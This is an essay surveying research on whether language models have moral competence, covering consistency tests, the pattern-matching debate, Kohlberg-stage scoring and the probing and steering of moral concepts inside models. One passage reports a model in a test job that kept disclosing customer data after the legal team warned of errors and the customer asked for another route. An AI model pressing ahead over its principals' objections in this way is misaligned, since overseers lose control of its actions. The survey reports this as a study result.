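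They read the probability of each choice directly. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked violation in every pair with a probability of at least 0.5. Only 8 sets fitted when the required probability was 0.9, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2, which also met the weaker standard in 10 of its 12 sets. The researchers interpreted this as partial and unstable structure, but it is still far from random. If a model tossed a coin for each pair, its choices would fit a single ranking with a probability of 7!/2²¹, or about once in 400 sets.

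The effect of order is more damaging. Swapping the two acts in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of circles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second mildest. A preference for whichever act comes first could explain this reversal. It could even produce a perfect ranking if every pair followed the order of one master list, so transitivity alone doesn't show that a model is weighing values. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that order also shifts people's moral choices, though earlier research found that human moral judgements can be transitive once it allowed for some variability. It is still unclear whether order affects models more than people.

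When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models showed a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty mildest. For three of these, the ranking matched none of their individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call the result an artefact of averaging. That may be too harsh, because averaging over both orders of the options is the standard way to cancel out a preference for the first one, and what remains could be a real but weak tendency. However, a user who asks once gets an individual choice rather than the average.

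### Coherence when a model acts

Some models can take actions in software as well as give opinions, and their choices of action amount to verdicts. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) argue that such a system is coherent only if its choices stay the same when the relevant features do and respond when those features change. In September 2026 they tested nine models on three invented jobs: monitoring a chemical leak, deciding whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and answering questions about a bank's use of personal data. None involved an insult, and the researchers considered both available choices defensible in each job.

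They measured four things. Stability is whether five paraphrases of a case lead to the same rate of choosing an action. Decisiveness is whether that rate is far from 50%. The third property, monotonicity, concerns what happens as one relevant quantity rises in steps, such as the size of the leak. The rate of choosing an action may stay level, climb or fall, but it shouldn't go back and forth. Leaving aside a correction for noise, the measure is

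monotonicity = |last rate − first rate| / sum of the sizes of all the steps

Suppose a model condemns the surgeon's remark 20%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 80% of the time as the audience grows. The net change is 60 points and the steps add up to 80, so the score is 60/80, or 0.75. The fourth property, which the researchers call Pareto viability, is whether the model picks the right option when everyone affected prefers it and everyone in authority permits it.

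Monotonicity was mostly good, with only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and job scoring below 0.9, but stability was often poor. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing moved the rate by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had given matching verdicts on nine or ten of Madur's ten pairs. Each rate came from 100 runs, so chance can't explain a gap that large. A likely reason for the contrast is that Madur's set included many scenarios on which models readily agree, while Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas with good arguments on both sides and embedded them in longer instructions. Even in close cases, though, a coherent judge's verdict wouldn't depend on the phrasing.

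Success on one job was a poor predictor of success on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score, which combines the four properties, was 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data questions. Three jobs are a small sample, and Libert and colleagues present the scores as a demonstration of the method and include no human comparison.

They also worry that training models to do well on these measures could make them rigid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive about disclosing data to customers, and kept disclosing it even after the legal team warned that the documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. A model that condemned every use of "let the adults talk" would likewise be stable, decisive and monotonic. It could score badly only on the fourth measure, if the test included a case in which two old friends both enjoy the joke.

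## Moral understanding or patterns from training text

A chatbot could condemn the surgeon's remark, identify the contempt in it and give the same verdict a week later, just by repeating what people usually write about such remarks. A person with no idea why the remark was wrong could do the same with a good handbook. To tell whether a model is doing more than repeating, researchers need to explain what moral understanding adds to a correct answer.

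### What understanding adds to a correct verdict

Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, restates an account she first published in 2009. On this account, people who understand why an act is wrong correctly judge that it is wrong and what makes it wrong, and they have six abilities to at least some extent. The table applies these abilities to the surgeon's remark, assuming that it was wrong because it treated the nurse as a lesser person. In the similar case, a manager pats an adult assistant on the head after a presentation.

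| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | See the point when a colleague explains what was wrong with the remark |
| Explain the wrong in one's own words | Tell the surgeon why an apology is due |
| Get from the reason to the verdict | Hear that the remark treated the nurse as a lesser person, and conclude that it was wrong |
| Do the same in a similar case | Hear that the pat treated the assistant like a child, and conclude that it was wrong |
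| Get from the verdict to the reason | Hear that the remark was wrong, and work out why |
| Do the same in a similar case | Hear that the pat was wrong, and work out why |

Knowing the right verdict takes much less than understanding why it is right. In an example adapted from Hills, a woman asks a priest she rightly trusts whether she may help a seriously ill friend to die. If he gives her the answer without the reasons, she may know what to do, but only he has responded to what makes it right. Even knowing the reason may not be enough for understanding. A new doctor who hears that the surgeon's remark was wrong because it treated the nurse like a child can repeat this and still see nothing wrong with the pat on the head.

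Hills thinks people can also understand without knowing. Someone might read in an otherwise very inaccurate textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths. The book is too unreliable to give them knowledge that he was evil, but they can still understand why he was. If Hills is right, the uneven quality of models' training text doesn't by itself rule out moral understanding.

Moral competence can mean producing acceptable outputs because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Competence in this sense doesn't require an ability to explain. An experienced nurse might never talk down to juniors because she sees that it would belittle them, yet be very bad at explaining why. Kilov and colleagues instead define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* uses a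 questionnaire by Georg Lind, who defines it as deliberating consistently in line with Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. A high score on Lind's test wouldn't show that the relevant considerations had produced a model's verdicts.

Caring about what is right is also different from understanding it. A skilled bully may understand exactly why "let the adults talk" belittles the nurse, and choose the line for that reason. According to Hills, full moral virtue requires the right feelings, desires and actions as well as understanding. So GPT-5's readiness to help with taboo acts that it condemned isn't evidence that it failed to understand why people object to them.

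Hills adds that virtuous people use their moral understanding to reach their verdicts, rather than merely having it. A model could pass all six tests in the table and still reach its verdicts some other way. This is a real possibility because, in the self-driving-car dilemmas that Mayne and colleagues used, models' explanations did little to help predict their choices in similar cases.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (Sliwa, 2017) argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list, which is about explanations and conclusions, leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. On this view, the inarticulate nurse can have full moral understanding, and so, perhaps, could a model that explains itself badly. But if someone has to have been humiliated, or something like it, to understand fully why humiliation is wrong, a model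 cannot gain that full understanding from text alone.

### The argument from pattern-matching

Many people reject the idea that models understand any of this, on the grounds that models only reproduce patterns in text. Spelled out, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Similar text in a model's training can explain whatever the model writes about a moral case.
2. Producing an answer that similar text can explain takes no moral understanding.
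3. An answer that takes no understanding to produce is no evidence of understanding.
4. So a model's answers about moral cases are no evidence that it understands them.

The third premise, which people usually leave unstated, is false. An answer is evidence of understanding if a model that understands is more likely to give it than a model that doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with understanding would answer a famous dilemma well 95% of the time, and a pure imitator 90% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model understands should raise that to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, after seeing a good answer. If the figures for an unfamiliar case were 80% and 20%, a good answer should raise it to 80%. The argument is therefore strong against treating good answers to famous dilemmas as evidence of understanding, but its strength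 for unfamiliar cases depends on how well an imitator would handle them.

The first premise is false if "similar" means nearly identical. A case with 30 features that can each vary in two ways has 2³⁰ versions, over a billion, and no body of text covers them all. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, adds that language models are far smaller than the text they learn from, so they can't be lookup tables with a stored answer for every question.

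A model that hasn't memorized its answers can still rely on crude rules. For example, the rule "condemn any remark that likens an adult to a child" would give the right verdict on thousands of new cases. There is some evidence that older models used such rules. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the academic research group MINT Lab, describes a 2022 study of when it is acceptable to break a rule. The models in that study relied heavily on the literal rule and on associations with particular words.

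We can expose a crude rule by finding a case where it gives the wrong answer. Suppose the surgeon says "let the others speak" in Polish, and faulty translation software plays "let the adults talk" into the nurse's earpiece. A model that reacts only to the phrase will condemn the surgeon, but one that has grasped why the phrase is objectionable should recognise that the surgeon expressed no contempt, even though the nurse understandably feels hurt. If "similar text" is broad enough to cover a correct answer here, it has to include general patterns that connect contempt, meaning and blame. Much of Hills's list is the ability to apply connections like these.

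Results on unfamiliar cases are mixed. When Kilov and colleagues replaced tidy vignettes with new ones containing irrelevant detail, several models did somewhat worse than the public at identifying what mattered. MINT Lab concludes that standard tests may spare models much of the moral reasoning. It also cites a 2024 study that compared the values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract with their judgements of concrete cases. The values the models endorsed explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements, compared with 17% to 38% among people.

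This looks like a failure to carry a reason from one case to another, but the comparison with people may be unfair. Among people, the link exists because those who care more about loyalty, for example, also condemn disloyalty more. Repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance, so they could show almost no link even if the model applied the same values every time.

### Learning morality from other people

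The second premise of the argument, that an answer explained by similar text takes no understanding, would also cast doubt on people's moral understanding. Children learn most of their early moral views from what others tell them, and nobody concludes that adults therefore understand nothing. Gilestro similarly points out that nobody discounts what human experts know because they learned it from books. Hills thinks that adults should ideally make up their own minds, but says that trust has a crucial role in moral education because a learner needs some moral claims to start from. Erich Matthew Jones goes much further, arguing that philosophers should take seriously the idea that testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs.

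A sceptic can reply that children don't learn from words alone. A child who says "let the adults talk" to a younger brother sees him look upset, and has probably been told the same thing. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make this point more generally with a thought experiment about an octopus, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI. A very intelligent octopus listens in on the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of the pair. It succeeds until a reply depends on something it has never been able to observe. The octopus might learn that "let the adults talk" brings an angry answer without knowing what an adult is.

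Whether this shows a lack of understanding depends on what gives words their meaning. If meaning requires a connection between words and things in the world, the octopus is missing something essential. Other theories hold that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words or from the inferences it supports. For example, calling something a dog implies that it is an animal. Freire and colleagues doubt that the inferential theory fits language models, partly because it assumes prior representations of the world that don't come from language. The theory seems more promising for "demeaning" than for "dog", though, since much of what people know about "demeaning" is that it implies someone was wronged and is probably owed an apology.

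Learning to predict can also produce more than surface associations. Freire and colleagues describe a model that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its moves changed. By analogy, a model that learns to predict what people write about insults might develop some representation of who looks down on whom. If it used this representation to explain verdicts and judge new cases, it would be odd to say that it had patterns instead of understanding, because these are abilities that Hills attributes to understanding.

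Hills's account requires a person to judge that the act is wrong, as well as to have the abilities, so someone who thinks that models make no judgements can accept every result about their abilities and still deny that they understand. John Searle's Chinese Room is the classic argument of this type. A man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and his answers convince people outside the room that he understands the language. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, replies that no single region of the brain understands language either, yet the whole brain does. This shows that a whole can understand something that a part of it doesn't, but not that the whole room, or a whole language model, understands anything.

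More broadly, Gilestro complains that critics treat a model's good performance as no evidence at all. He compares them to Thomas Jefferson, who dismissed the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston, as imitation without real imagination. Nothing she wrote could have changed Jefferson's mind, because he had decided in advance what she could be. Gilestro stresses that the two moral situations aren't comparable, and that he is discussing intelligence, not consciousness.

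The comparison is a fair warning against scepticism that no result could change. But Wheatley's readers had good reason to think she understood her poems, because she was a human being like them. A model produces text in a very different way from a person, so similar answers are weaker evidence of a similar grasp. A charge of mimicry is still reasonable if the person making it says which result would prove it wrong.

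### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, tried to specify such results in a paper in *Nature* in February 2026. They discuss what they call the facsimile problem, which Freire and colleagues describe as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Unlike the pattern-matching argument, this is a claim about tests. It implies only that good answers to well-known questions can't show whether a model is morally competent. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly worry that existing evaluations may not assess the moral reasoning that models need in real use.

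The paper recommends questions that models won't have seen and that make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear, according to the UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. One of the paper's examples is a case of artificial insemination in which the same man becomes both a father and a half-brother. A model that relied on surface resemblance might object to incest even though none occurred.

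The group also recommends varying many details of each case, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's judgement should change only with the relevant details. Because changes in question format can reverse a model's answers, the researchers want each case to appear in several wordings and formats.

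They add that norms differ between cultures and areas of life, a problem that no clever test can remove. A remark that demeans a nurse in one country may be ordinary teasing in another, so a single answer key would mark some reasonable verdicts wrong. They suggest that evaluations may eventually have to be culture-specific.

May told the UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. The tests he recommends could change his mind, so his scepticism isn't the kind that Gilestro objects to. But the tests rely on unfamiliar cases, and once researchers publish a case and others discuss it, it can end up in the next model's training text, so researchers have to keep writing new ones.

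Moral understanding also should not require perfection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that people often cannot defend their moral intuitions, and that the order in which they read hypothetical cases affects their judgements, even when they are professional philosophers. If every such lapse showed a lack of understanding, hardly anyone would understand morality. The abilities Hills describes come in degrees, so it is fairer to compare how often models and people fail, and on what kinds of cases.

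### Mature reasons and mismatched choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* argues for the hypothesis of moral ventriloquism, that models only sound like mature moral reasoners. The researchers gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. In one, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. The models gave more than 600 responses, answering directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or in the role of a moral philosopher. Another model assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

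| Stage | Main concern | Models | People, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Punishment and self-interest | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Rights and agreed principles | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | 5% |

The exact figures should be read with some caution. The models' percentages imply an average stage of 5.1, but the researchers' reported averages for the three prompt styles come to about 5.4. One source they cite for the human comparison, a survey about self-driving cars, recorded people's choices but not their reasons. Neither problem is large enough to account for the broad contrast.

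In "moral decoupling", a model gives a stage 5 or 6 justification for a choice that fits stage 3 or 4 better. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Across all the models, reasons and choices were still fairly closely associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, so decoupling is a weakness of some models rather than a general feature of how models reason.

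It is also unclear what it means for a choice to belong to a stage. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons because reasons from almost any stage can support the same choice. A man might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison, because the law forbids it or because he respects the chemist's rights. A mismatch between a model's reason and its choice is therefore only as convincing as the case for assigning that choice to a stage. A contradiction within what the model writes would be better evidence, because recognising it requires no theory of stages. For example, a model might write that everyone on the ward deserves equal respect, then advise the surgeon not to apologise because senior staff set the tone.

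The stage theory also isn't a very fair test of understanding for other reasons. It describes how people develop as they grow up, which models don't do. Someone who learned about ethics entirely from constitutions and philosophy books would also talk mostly about rights and principles, and might understand them well. The scoring may also be circular, as the researchers acknowledge. Developers reward models for answers that mention rights and avoid harm, and answers in much the same language score at Kohlberg's top stages. A higher-stage answer also isn't always better. The most perceptive response to "let the adults talk" may be that the nurse trusted the surgeon and now feels small in front of her colleagues, which sounds more like stage 3 than stage 6.

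The researchers rely heavily on how little the stage varied between dilemmas. They conclude that a system with identical outputs for different problems isn't reasoning about the problems at all. But a stage is a very coarse label. One answer can appeal to a patient's right to the truth and another to a starving family's right to food, and both will count as stage 5. The results show that models can easily produce mature moral language, but the researchers themselves say it would take evidence from inside the models to show that no moral reasoning is behind it.

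### Looking for moral concepts inside a model

A linear probe is a simple test of whether the activations at one layer of a model carry a particular piece of information. In a small model called OLMo-2 1B, these form a list of 2,048 numbers. The probe multiplies each number h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b

Researchers adjust the weights and the constant b until, for example, sentences about cruelty score above zero and matching neutral sentences score below it. Then they check whether the probe works on sentences that weren't used to fit it. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers can compare two concepts by the angle between their directions. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

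Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six such probes on three small open models without fine-tuning. The probes covered care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the categories of Moral Foundations Theory in psychology. The six directions would nearly coincide if the models represented only moral content in general, and would be close to right angles if they represented the categories as unrelated. The average cosine between directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013, or about 89 degrees, for a set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore seem to represent the six concerns as different but related. The directions didn't form the groups the theory predicts, but with only six categories the test had little chance of detecting them.

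Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so it could have separated almost any two sets of sentences perfectly. The evidence therefore comes from the test sentences, and there were only 16 per category. Reblitz-Richardson also concedes that the shared part of the six directions might reflect emotionally charged language in general rather than morality.

The same doubt about data applies to a finding on dilemmas. The direction for a conflict between two values, such as care and authority, lay partly in the plane formed by the directions for those values. The part in the plane was 2.7 times as large as for mismatched pairs. Most of the direction lay outside the plane, and Reblitz-Richardson interprets this remainder as a representation of the conflict itself. However, there were only 20 scenarios for each kind of conflict, so much of the remainder could equally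 be noise.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found similar distinctions in seven larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each studied before and after fine-tuning. The researchers found a direction for each of five moral concerns by subtracting the average activations for other cases from the average for cases about that concern. These directions also helped to pick out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concern, although the weakest did little better than guessing. In one Llama model, the researchers divided care into components that responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress. The nurse's humiliation would presumably count as emotional distress.

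All seven models made these distinctions before fine-tuning, so training to predict text was enough to produce them. Fine-tuning strengthened some distinctions and weakened others, and it can have a large effect on verdicts, as the layer-replacement experiment on harmful side effects showed.

Yu, Yi and colleagues conclude that models do more than mimic moral language. A model that could only detect that something was wrong would not need an organised set of moral categories. But a thesaurus also lists words for cruelty, unfairness and disloyalty under separate but neighbouring headings, and it understands nothing. The important question is whether a model uses the categories to reach its verdicts.

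### Does the verdict use the representation?

A successful probe can't show whether a model understands morality or has learned patterns from its training text. Activations carry a great deal of information that plays no part in a given answer. A probe trained on the surgeon's case might detect the nurse's name, the length of the story or the speaker's contempt equally well. Freire and colleagues make the same point about models in general, arguing that being able to read information from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

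To find out whether moral directions influence a model's answers, researchers have to change its activations. Yu, Yi and colleagues added each direction to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about its values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, endorsement of that concern rose roughly in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. This is much better evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the directions can influence a model's answers, but it doesn't show that they normally do. Agreeing with a statement about compassion is also a different task from judging a particular insult.

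Removing a direction comes closer to testing its normal role. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) did something like this while investigating whether models confuse different kinds of goodness. It used 68 sentences describing acts from very good to very bad, with and without grammatical errors. People's ratings of how moral and how grammatical the sentences were were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but some models mixed the two up. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in villages.

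The table shows how closely models' ratings followed human ratings of the same sentences.

| Model | Grammar ratings: match with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: match with human moral ratings | Moral ratings: match with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
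| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Closed models such as GPT-5.4 Nano didn't confuse morality with grammar, but they did confuse it with monetary value. GPT-5.4 Nano's estimates of what an object was worth correlated at 0.46 with the morality of the act described in the same sentence, so it tended to give an object such as a clock a lower value when the sentence also described a crime.

Bad deeds lowered ratings for grammar and price, but grammatical errors and cheap objects hardly affected moral ratings. This suggests that moral disapproval spills over into other judgements, as it may into judgements of intention in the Knobe effect. The confusion is therefore weaker evidence against the idea that models grasp morality than it first appears.

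Cho and colleagues then located a direction for moral goodness in three open models and reversed it while the models answered. In Qwen2.5 7B, the match between the model's moral ratings and human ones on a separate set of 464 scenarios fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The reversal also affected some other ratings. Grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between estimated and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, but ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, didn't change. The researchers had first tried removing the direction, which didn't give reliable results. Reversing it pushes the model the opposite way, so the experiment has some of the weakness of the questionnaire study. A match of 0.68 is still fairly high, which suggests that much of what produces the moral ratings lies elsewhere in the model.

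None of these studies looked for a representation of contempt or of lower worth. Researchers could look for one by comparing remarks that demean someone with equally unpleasant remarks that don't, such as a rude comment about a colleague's tie. If they found one, they could suppress it and test the model on unfamiliar cases, including the pat on the head and the faulty translation. If the model stopped condemning the pat but still condemned theft and lying, its verdicts on demeaning acts would depend on something more specific than a general response to unpleasant text.
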